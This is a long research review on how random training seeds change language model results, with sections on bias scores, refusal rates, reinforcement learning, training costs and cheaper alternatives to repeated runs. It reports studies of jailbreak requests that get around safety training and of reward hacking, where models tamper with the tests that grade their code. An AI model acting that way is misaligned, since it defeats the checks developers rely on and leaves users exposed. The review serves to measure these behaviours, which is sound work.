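Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used complete pre-training runs, with ten seeds at each of the five model sizes in PolyPythias. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct.

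At the smaller sizes, some seeds had not learned the task by the end of training, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds had. The successful models learned it at very different points in training, and larger models usually did so earlier. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. A model contains many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Before the jump, two important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token that needed copying. To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into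 the earlier one, without changing its weights. This recovered most of the improvement.

A simpler experiment suggests why the timing is random. The researchers trained small networks to calculate 16 output bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped abruptly. The drop they examined came when two attention heads found the right inputs for one output. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right inputs from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

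These tasks are much narrower than a benchmark, since the main analysis of each uses a single prompt. The random timing still matters for tests of finished models, because a developer stops training at a fixed point. If a model would have learned a skill slightly later, the evaluator records that it lacks the skill.

### Bias scores

Sellam and colleagues tested gender bias by building five systems on each BERT model to identify which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied between pre-training seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2 percent, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. This score is the correlation, across 60 occupations, between a system's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the actual gender balance in that occupation.

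Some of this spread comes from training the pronoun systems and not from BERT. To see how much, the researchers averaged the five scores for each pre-training seed, which gave 0.45 ± 0.11. They then averaged sets of five scores drawn at random from all the systems, regardless of BERT model. If pre-training made no difference, these averages should vary about as much, but their spread was only ± 0.05. Training the pronoun systems can therefore explain only about a fifth of the variance between pre-training seeds, and pre-training explains the rest.

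They then trained 25 more pronoun systems on each of five BERT models. One model had a bias score of 0.571, compared with 0.368 for another, and the Multi-Bootstrap gave p = 0.009 for the difference. They appear to have chosen this pair from the ten possible pairs after seeing the results, which would make the p-value weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the pair in advance.

Bias scores also varied a great deal between seeds in the PolyPythias runs, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests cause this variation, because some are short or contain poor questions. That objection is weaker for the BERT result, because the average over five separately trained systems would not keep differing by pre-training seed if the score were only noise. However, the same models might not be the most biased on 60 other occupations.

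### Safety training

Safety tests usually examine one trained model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether the results would hold for another model trained in the same way. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights, from three pre-training runs on each of 25 data recipes. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests worded to get around its safety training.

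| What differed between two models | Average correlation of their results, request by request |
|---|---|
| Only the seed for safety training | 0.984 |
| The pre-training seed | 0.811 |
| The pre-training seed and the data recipe | 0.779 |

These figures are corrected for random variation in repeated answers. Changing the pre-training seed affected which requests a model refused far more than changing the data did. The same was true of smaller models, and a check against human labels on four models supported this finding.

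Another laboratory cannot recreate the same model by reusing its published seed. The researchers retrained one model twice with its original starting weights and data order. The correlation between these three models, including the original, averaged 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds of the same recipe. Rounding differences like those that change answers at temperature 0 also occur in training, where they can grow over a long run.

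The share of requests that a model fails to refuse depended more on the data. The data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in this share, the pre-training run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent. These figures are rough because there were only 25 recipes, and the interval for the recipe's 49 percent runs from 12 to 70 percent. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model of each, the order was the reverse of the one found with the full set of models 23.4 percent of the time.

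Later fine-tuning adds more variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers.

Studies of unwanted behaviour often lack the resources for such repeats. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It covers eight models and thirteen datasets, with one training seed for each of the 104 combinations. The paper acknowledges that its intervals reflect the choice of evaluation data and not the full variation between fine-tuning runs.

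### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the spread between seeds differs widely between set-ups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs of the same configuration. With that much variation, by the usual formula, showing a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each method, and showing a gain of 2 points takes about 99. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found smaller standard deviations across three seeds in models trained to write code: at most about half a point for a 32-billion-parameter model, and about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model.

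Some training recipes can succeed with some seeds and fail with others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to play games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other, and plotted every run. In one game, six of eight seeds learned a strategy with high rewards, and the other two learned to always exploit the other player. The weaker runs had a technical fault in which the probabilities used for training drifted away from those used for generating text, and the models began to ignore the required format. The paper calls the method robust because most seeds succeeded, but with only eight runs, the 95% interval for the share that succeeds is 35% to 97%.

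*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a more extreme case with fewer runs. An agent with 8 billion parameters was trained on the extra task of predicting its next observation. Two of three seeds collapsed and did not recover, while the third gave the study's best result with accurate prediction targets. Running only the third seed would have made the method look successful and missed the collapses.

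The timing of a behaviour can also vary between runs. One example is reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in the marking instead of doing the task, such as by tampering with the tests that check a program. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. Runs of the same recipe reached this point at different steps, so Deng et al. aimed to predict a distribution of onset times instead of a single step.

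Eight recipes had ten runs each. Repeatedly splitting the ten runs into two groups of five and using the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other gave an average error of 24 percent. Rankings of the eight recipes by onset had a correlation of only 0.67 between the two groups. A developer who runs each recipe once to find out which is safer has even less data than a group of five provides.

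Averaging over several benchmarks can hide a skill that varies more between seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) used three seeds to train a model that answers questions about images. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 1.08 points overall but 3.36 points on CharXiv, which tests the reading of scientific charts. A single benchmark would vary more anyway because it has fewer questions than the pooled set, and three seeds are too few to estimate either standard deviation well.

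Some behaviours can stay stable across training seeds even when accuracy varies widely. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek model, accuracy varied by 7.7 points between seeds, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

### Why a mean and standard deviation mislead

If 70 percent of the training runs of a recipe learn a skill and score about 90 percent on it, while the rest score about 10 percent, the mean is about 66 percent and the standard deviation is about 37 points. No run scores near 66 percent, and the mean plus one standard deviation is above 100 percent.

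With three runs, which is a common number, the chance that all of them land in the same cluster is 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. The researcher would then see scores such as 89, 90 and 91 and calculate a 95% interval of about 87.5 to 92.5, which looks precise but misses the true mean by more than 20 points. If the runs split between the clusters, the interval contains the true mean but is too wide to be useful, extending below 0 and above 100. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 63% of the time. A researcher needs nine runs to bring the chance of seeing only one cluster below 5%.

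*CRAX* (2026) is a reinforcement-learning benchmark with eight simulated control tasks. On two of them, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not.

A standard deviation also doesn't show how the results are distributed. A value of 5 points could mean that scores are spread evenly around the average, or that nine runs in ten score the same and the tenth scores 17 points lower. A developer who can test a model before releasing it may accept an occasional bad run, since it is easy to spot and discard. But if nobody tests for the behaviour that fails, the developer may release the bad model.

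### Reporting every run and the share that succeed

When there are only a few runs, researchers can print every score, which takes less space than a plot and omits nothing. If the outcomes form clusters, they should also report how many runs succeeded and, separately, the average score of those that did. This shows whether a new recipe makes success more likely or makes successful runs better. They should define success before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose a threshold that favours their recipe. In the addition experiment, the clusters were far apart, so any threshold between them would have given a similar share of successful runs.

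Reports should also give an interval for any share of runs. For failures, a useful upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still produce as few failures as were observed, or fewer, 5 percent of the time. If none of n runs failed, this is the rate f for which (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Runs | Failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
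| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

One successful run shows that a recipe can work but gives almost no information about how often it fails. Comparing two recipes by their success rates also takes many runs, about 60 of each to detect an improvement from 70 to 90 percent with 80 percent power. Using a continuous measure of the skill does not remove the need for many runs if the runs form clusters on that measure as well.

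Researchers should report the number of runs that crashed or that they stopped early. If they normally restart a run when it goes wrong, the restart rule is part of the training procedure, and the average over the completed runs is a fair estimate of the procedure's performance. Readers still need the number of discarded runs to work out the cost and to judge whether a laboratory that monitors its runs less closely would get the same result.

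Reports of onset times also need to give the share of runs that had reached onset by each training step. Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset for runs in which hacking never became dominant, so an average that includes these runs depends on when the researchers stopped training. The share at each step avoids this problem, and a developer planning a shorter run can use it to see the risk up to the step where that run would end.

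## What a single frontier training run leaves unknown

A developer can report the share of runs that succeed only if it has repeated the same training recipe several times. Developers normally train a frontier model only once, and the usual explanation is cost.

### The price of a repeat

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $490 million, a figure it calculated from the rental price of the chips and, separately, from their depreciation and the electricity they used. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated $40 million for GPT-4.

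Many leading models used less computing power to train than Grok 4. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders generally overestimate the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that this figure includes post-training, and a reply adds that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations.

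Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform per second, and its utilization is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. The cost estimate assumes an Nvidia chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $225 million. The assumed ranges for pre-training, 15 to 35 percent utilization and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, give costs from $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a model trained with a lot of it would cost more per operation.

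Anthropic could pay for a repeat at these prices. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One repeat at $225 million would have added about 2 percent to that total. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the company’s $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

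Final training runs also take up a fairly small part of research budgets. Denain and Wu compared three developers, using company documents and their own estimates of training costs.

| Developer | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Extra cost of training every final model five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 38% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 49% |
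| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 90% |

Training each final model twice would have raised OpenAI's spending on research computing by about a tenth. The last column is four times the share because five runs require four extra ones. The rest of the money went to things like small experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars.

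Repeating a training run also ties up chips that the developer wants for its next model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. Sellam and colleagues needed about 1,728 chip-hours for each of their BERT models, on much slower chips, so they could train 25 copies without giving up anything comparable. To repeat a run, a frontier developer would have to delay its next model or buy more chips, and it would probably expect a larger gain from spending the same money on improving its training method.

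### What more runs would reveal

One run isn't enough to calculate the variance between seeds, because the formula divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero. Two or more runs are enough, but the estimate is poor when there are only a few. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that each run costs as much as Grok 4. "SD" is the standard deviation calculated from the runs.

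| Runs | Total cost | 95% interval for the recipe's average score | Range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 billion | Cannot be calculated | Unknown |
| 2 | $1.0 billion | ± 9.0 SD | 0.4 to 32 SD |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | ± 2.5 SD | 0.5 to 6.3 SD |
| 5 | $2.5 billion | ± 1.2 SD | 0.6 to 2.9 SD |
| 10 | $4.9 billion | ± 0.7 SD | 0.7 to 1.8 SD |

Suppose two runs of the same training recipe score 70 and 72 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the recipe's average score runs from 58 to 84 percent, because two scores can easily be close by chance even when scores vary a lot between runs. If a third run scores 71 percent, the interval narrows to between 68.5 and 73.5 percent.

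With two runs, most of the width of the 95% confidence interval comes from not knowing the true standard deviation. If the developer knew it from other evidence, the interval would be plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations with one run and 1.4 with two. A trustworthy value from elsewhere would therefore narrow the interval more than a second run would.

A second run is more useful as a warning that results vary widely across seeds. If two runs differ by ten points, the true standard deviation is probably at least 3 points, and the developer can't treat one run as typical. But a second run often doesn't reveal the problem. If 30 percent of seeds fail to learn some skill, two runs will differ on it only 42 percent of the time, and if 10 percent fail, only 18 percent of the time.

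The case for repeating a training run is stronger when the developer gives the resulting models every test it has, rather than a single benchmark. A few models would then provide an estimate of seed variance for each test, including safety tests. The estimates would be imprecise, but they would at least separate abilities that hardly vary between seeds from ones that vary by tens of points.

Results from repeated training runs go out of date quickly. Developers change their training recipe between models, so a precise average for the old recipe has little use once the new one is ready. The standard deviation might still carry over, but nobody can be sure without repeating runs of the new recipe too, because the amount of variation depends on the length and stability of training.

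### Claims about released models

Seed variance doesn't matter to a hospital that buys access to a model or a regulator who tests it for dangerous abilities, because every customer uses the same released weights. Most published scores support claims about released weights. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The interval can't show what the model would have scored if Google had trained it again.

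Limits on what developers may build can also apply to individual models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses the proposal and publishes Anthropic's pre-training losses. Checking whether a model has crossed a limit once pre-training is finished only requires measuring that model, so seed variance is irrelevant.

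### Claims that need seed variance

Seed variance matters when a developer wants to predict whether a run will cross the limit. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but loss depends on the seed. In the experiment described earlier with models of 300 million weights, the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs. If a developer forecast a loss 0.005 short of the limit and its runs varied as much as those did, about one in four would cross it. Frontier models may well vary less, but a developer that has trained each recipe only once doesn't know whether its own do.

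Seed effects are less of a problem for trends across many models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If each model had its own pre-training run, the scatter around the line already includes seed effects, along with everything else that moves a model off the trend. A seed effect of 0.008 would equal more than four months of progress at the old rate but less than three weeks at the new one. It could easily change the order of neighbouring models in the slow period but is much too small to produce the acceleration.

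The same scores can support a claim about particular models or a claim about how they were trained. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A customer choosing between these three models needs only an error bar for each score. Kaplan, however, uses the scores to illustrate that reinforcement learning can raise ability without better pre-training. To judge that claim, it would help to know how much the index varies when someone repeats the reinforcement learning. The three-point rise from 3.5 to 3.6 might be within that variation, and the ten-point rise from 3.5 to 3.7 is less likely to be, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

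Measuring seed variance matters most directly for claims that a training method works. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) give a fairly good example in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They asked whether a model learns more about solving, for example, probability problems from other probability problems or from problems in another field that are solved by the same method. They wrote 2,000 problems in four groups, one for each combination of two topics and two solution methods. They then fine-tuned five base models on one group at a time, using three seeds for each fine-tuning, and tested them on the other groups.

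Training on the same method beat training on the same topic by 8.2 to 16.2 points, depending on the base model. The researchers calculated their 95% intervals by averaging each problem's results over the three seeds and then resampling the problems, so the intervals leave out variation between training seeds. They state this in the paper and report each seed separately. Training on the same method did better in all 15 combinations of base model and seed, and in all 15 in a second experiment with other topics and methods. Readers can therefore be confident about the direction of the effect on these kinds of problems, but its size for any one base model is less certain than the interval suggests, because three seeds are too few to estimate the variation between seeds well.

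Safety treatments are usually harder to judge. A developer may find that a new stage of training makes its model refuse dangerous requests, and tests of the released model can confirm this, but they don't show whether the same stage will work on the next model. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, comparing one model from each of two data recipes ranked the recipes wrongly almost a quarter of the time. A regulator who accepts the treatment as a reason to test the next model less thoroughly is relying on seed variance being small, while one who tests every new model doesn't need to know whether the treatment will work again.

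### The released model is not a random draw

The formulas for seed variance assume that a run is a random draw from the possible runs of a recipe, but a released model usually isn't. If the loss spikes, engineers may restart from an earlier checkpoint. They also save many checkpoints and choose among them, and they may try several versions of post-training before picking one to release.

Choosing the best of several candidates makes the winner look better than it is. If the scores of five candidates differ only by chance, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the candidates' true level. With two candidates the figure is 0.56, and with ten it is 1.54. On a test where chance gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five gains about 1.7 points from luck.

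When candidates differ in true ability, part of the winner's lead reflects that difference. In the invented example with 500 questions and four answers each, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 point for true ability and 1.55 points for test scores. The best of five runs would score about 1.8 points above average, with about 0.75 points due to greater ability and about 1.05 to luck with these questions and answers. In general, the share due to ability is the variance of true ability divided by the variance of the scores, here 1.0²/1.55², or 42 percent.

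To support a claim about the released model, a developer can choose the model using one set of questions and report its score on another. Luck on the first set then does not inflate the reported score, and no additional training is needed.

If a laboratory always trains five candidates and releases the best, a claim about its recipe has to count that selection as part of the recipe, so one replicate consists of five runs. The released models would be better on average than single runs and would vary less, with about two thirds of the standard deviation if scores are normally distributed. Seed variance measured on unselected runs would describe a different procedure. Readers can tell which procedure was used only if the developer reports how many candidates it had and how it chose among them.

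BERT is one of the few well-known models whose released version has been compared with many later runs. On most language tests, the original fell within the range of the 25 copies that Sellam and colleagues trained. It beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than them on SQuAD, a reading test. If all 26 models had been trained the same way, the original would have had about a 4 percent chance of ranking first on any given test, so one such result across several tests is not very surprising. But the original's exact training data were not available, and Sellam and colleagues also changed some settings, so they suggest that both chance and differences in training may be responsible. Because nobody could repeat the original training exactly, even 25 copies could not show how much luck had affected its results.

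### How two other fields report unrepeatable cases

Climate scientists cannot rerun the Earth's weather to see how a tiny disturbance would have changed it, so they rerun a simulation. Researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran the same climate model at least 30 times for the years 1920 to 2100. Every run had the same greenhouse gases, and the starting air temperatures differed by about as much as a computer's rounding error. After a few simulated weeks, the daily weather in one run was unrelated to that in the others, and in some regions even trends over several decades differed.

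Climate researchers report the average of such runs as the effect of greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and the spread as natural variability. An observed trend that differs from the average but falls within the spread is compatible with the simulation. Similarly, a released AI model's score can differ from its recipe's average even if everything went as planned. A climate model that varies too little would make normal variation look anomalous. The nearest equivalent for AI is to repeat smaller or partial training runs, but these may not vary as much as full runs.

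Psychologists and special-education researchers use single-case experiments when they can't recruit a group, for instance because a condition is rare. They measure one person repeatedly without the treatment, then introduce it, withdraw it and reintroduce it, continuing to measure throughout. If the person's behaviour changes each time, coincidence is unlikely to be the explanation. The report normally includes a graph showing every measurement, and its conclusion is about that person.

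Researchers then support general claims by repeating the experiment on other people. In 2010, a panel for the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, asked for at least three attempts to demonstrate an effect at different times within a study. Before treating a set of such studies as evidence for a practice, the panel wanted at least five studies from three research teams, with 20 cases in total.

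This logic suits anything a developer can switch on and off in a finished model, such as a system prompt or a filter. Training is harder to withdraw, but a developer can treat its successive models as separate cases. Goudarzi and colleagues tested five base models, which are cases in this sense, and they describe their average as a summary of those five rather than an estimate for models in general. Single-case researchers would expect this caution.

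A company's past releases can therefore provide some evidence about a safety treatment even if the company never trained any model twice. If the treatment worked in five successive models, and each had the same chance of failure, that chance could still be as high as 45 percent under the 5 percent rule used earlier for runs without failures. The models also differ in size and data, so successes across them cover more varied conditions than reruns would, but a failure would be harder to explain.

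## Cheaper substitutes for repeating a full training run

A developer that trains a frontier model only once can still look for evidence of how much a different seed would have changed the model. The options in the table cost less than a second full run, but each leaves out some of the variation a second run would show.

| Substitute | Training cost of one repeat | Variation it includes | Variation it misses |
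|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last 10% of pre-training | 10% of pre-training | Late choice and order of data | Initial weights, early data |
| Test neighbouring checkpoints | None | Fluctuation late in one run | Whatever the checkpoints share |
| Train a model with 1% of the compute | 1% of pre-training | All random choices, in a small model | Any change in variance with size |
| Repeat only the post-training | Depends on the recipe | Randomness in post-training | Randomness in pre-training |
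| Use a value from earlier models | None | Whatever the earlier repeats varied | Differences between recipes |

### Branching late in training

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn better when each training document starts with its web address. They had the resources for only one run per experiment. To estimate how much the scores might vary, they took an ordinary model with 1.6 billion weights and repeated the last 10 percent of its training three times, on three separate sets of text. The three versions averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 percent over ten benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Scores on single benchmarks varied by up to 0.9 points.

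A full run of this model took 1,536 GPU hours, so the two extra branches took about 310, or a fifth of a run. For a frontier model that cost $225 million to pre-train, each branch would cost about $22.5 million.

The average varied so little mainly because it combines ten benchmarks. If each benchmark varied independently by the amount observed, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. The branches therefore give no sign that late randomness raises or lowers all scores together. But with only three branches, the true standard deviation of the average could be as high as 0.6 points.

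Late branches also share the first 90 percent of training, and the early part seems to matter most. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made tiny changes to networks during training. These changes reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different solutions during an initial "chaotic" phase, but the effect weakened rapidly as training went on. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the PolyPythias models. The predictions of different seeds became more alike until about step 256, then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, even though every model kept improving. Those runs lasted at least 128,000 steps, so a branch at 90 percent starts long after the divergence.

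Branching earlier would capture more of this randomness but save less money. A branch that starts after 2 percent of training costs 98 percent as much as a full run.

Gao and colleagues' method raised the ten-benchmark average by 1.0 point. With one run of each method, a gain of that size is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between complete runs is below about 0.36 points. The standard deviation estimated from the late branches is 0.1, and the three complete runs of a different model with 3 billion weights, described earlier, had a standard deviation of about 0.25. Both estimates are below the limit, but neither is precise. The paper's other experiments are stronger evidence, because the method also helped at three other model sizes and on two other collections of text. If the method had no effect, all six comparisons would favor the same method only once in 32 times.

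### Neighbouring checkpoints

Developers already save checkpoints during training, so testing the last 20 requires no further training. Scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found a range of 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion weights. The paper proposed this fluctuation as a substitute for the spread between seeds because it takes less compute to measure.

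To test the idea, they trained 20 models of that size, which took about 23,000 GPU hours. Ten differed only in initial weights and ten only in data order. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the standard deviation between runs and between late checkpoints of the same run, and divided both by the average score. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise was closely correlated with noise from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

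This correlation shows that benchmarks with a lot of checkpoint noise also tend to have a lot of seed noise, which can help a developer decide which benchmarks to distrust. It does not show that the two kinds of noise are the same size. Much of the correlation could also arise because short benchmarks have more of both kinds of noise, and because dividing by a low average score makes both figures large. The 20 models also shared one recipe and one size. A more demanding test would compare recipes on a single benchmark to see whether those with more checkpoint noise also vary more between seeds.

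Checkpoints from one run share its seed effect, just as repeated answers from one model do. If a run never learned to convert units, all of its last 20 checkpoints will fail at conversions, and their scores may agree closely. *What Broke & Why* rejects checkpoint spread as a basis for calculating how many runs a comparison needs, but reports no experiment on this point. The spread also depends on the learning rate, which many recipes lower towards zero at the end of training. At a rate of zero the weights stop changing, so the last checkpoints would be identical however much results differed between seeds.

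A developer could partly correct for this by measuring the noise across seeds and across late checkpoints in small models. If scores vary 1.5 times as much across seeds as across checkpoints, the developer could multiply the large model's checkpoint noise by 1.5. This assumes that the ratio does not change with model size, which nobody has established.

Heineman and colleagues advise using about 20 checkpoints. For a model with 7 billion weights, the standard deviation from 20 checkpoints was almost always within 20 percent of the value from 30. But they drew the 20 from the same 30, so the two values were bound to be similar. Even with 20 independent checkpoints, the estimate would be within 20 percent of the true value only about 78 percent of the time, and neighbouring checkpoints are not fully independent.

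Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints can also make small-model experiments more predictive. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training sets would produce the better large model. When they scored models by their average over 30 benchmarks, averaging the last five checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. Checkpoint averaging reduces the fluctuation between checkpoints but does not remove the effect of the seed.

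### Repeating small models

Pre-training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, therefore needs about a hundredth of the compute, and ten such runs together need about a tenth of the compute of one full run. Unlike late branches, these small repeats can vary every random choice from the start, but they measure the variation of the smaller model, not the full-size one.

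Small repeats are hard to interpret because the evidence is mixed on whether seed variance shrinks predictably as models grow. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converged across seeds late in training, which suggests that variation shrinks, but their largest model had only 410 million weights, and they compared predictions, not benchmark scores. The only two failed runs in the same collection of models were of the largest size, which points the other way. So do Jordan's fine-tuned BERT models, since true accuracy varied ten times as much for the larger one.

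For larger models, researchers have mostly measured checkpoint noise. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for four sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models. The table gives the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints as a percentage of the average score.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
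| HumanEval (code) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Relative noise fell steadily with size in mathematics and code but not on the other three tests. Part of the fall comes from dividing the fluctuation by the score, which rises with size. If a score rose from 5 to 50 percent while its fluctuation stayed at one percentage point, the relative noise would fall from 20 to 2 percent.

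Skills that some runs learn and others miss also make extrapolation harder. If a share q of runs learns a skill, and learning it adds g points to the score, the skill contributes a standard deviation of g√(q(1 − q)) between runs. This is zero when no runs or all runs learn the skill, and g/2 when half of them do. Ten small runs that all fail to learn it would show no variation, even if half of the full-sized runs would succeed. The single-layer models in the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues are an example.

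A developer could measure the standard deviation across seeds at two small sizes and extrapolate to the full run, but extrapolating magnifies the error in those measurements. Suppose it trains ten models with a thousandth of the full compute and ten with a hundredth. Even if the standard deviation follows an exact power law, the extrapolated value is uncertain by a factor of more than five in either direction, because ten runs are too few to measure each standard deviation precisely.

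Repeated runs of a small model are better at finding unstable settings. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports five runs of a model with 111 million weights at each of several learning rates. The final loss hardly varied between runs, except when the highest learning rate was held constant throughout training. The loss then sometimes spiked, and some runs did not fully recover. A developer can use small runs to rule out such settings with little compute before the full run, although a setting that is stable in a small model may still be unstable in a large one.

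### Repeating only the post-training

A developer can also keep one pre-trained model and repeat its fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with new seeds. This measures the randomness of post-training at full size. Researchers do it fairly often with small models, and the spreads they find differ widely.

In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents find training data, fine-tune a model on it and read the results in each of five rounds. They ran two agents three times each on a model with 4 billion weights. Most standard deviations across the three runs were between one and three points, but the highest were 5.6 on mathematics and 6.9 on code. The paper describes the repeats as different training seeds, but two runs of the same agent on the same model shared only about 23 percent of their datasets, so the spread probably also reflects the agents' choice of data.

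In *Where and What to Reward?* (2025), two reinforcement learning runs of the same recipe differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except the science test GPQA, where they differed by 4.0. Dividing these differences by √2 gives estimated standard deviations of 2.8 points on GPQA and up to 1.5 points on the other benchmarks, though estimates from only two runs are very rough. Both runs scored well above models trained with a different kind of reward on open-ended tasks, so the second run was enough to support that comparison.

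*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a less reassuring example. It trained models three times with each of two rewards and measured an effect on their behaviour called the dependence gap.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The effect was statistically significant within every run, but with the accuracy reward it changed sign between runs. On average, the faithfulness reward produced a larger effect, but the difference is only about one standard error. Comparing only the second run with each reward would have shown a large and misleading contrast.

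Larger training sets do not reliably reduce the variance between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found only a weak correlation (−0.25) between training set size and this variance. Two of its tasks had high variance despite fairly large training sets.

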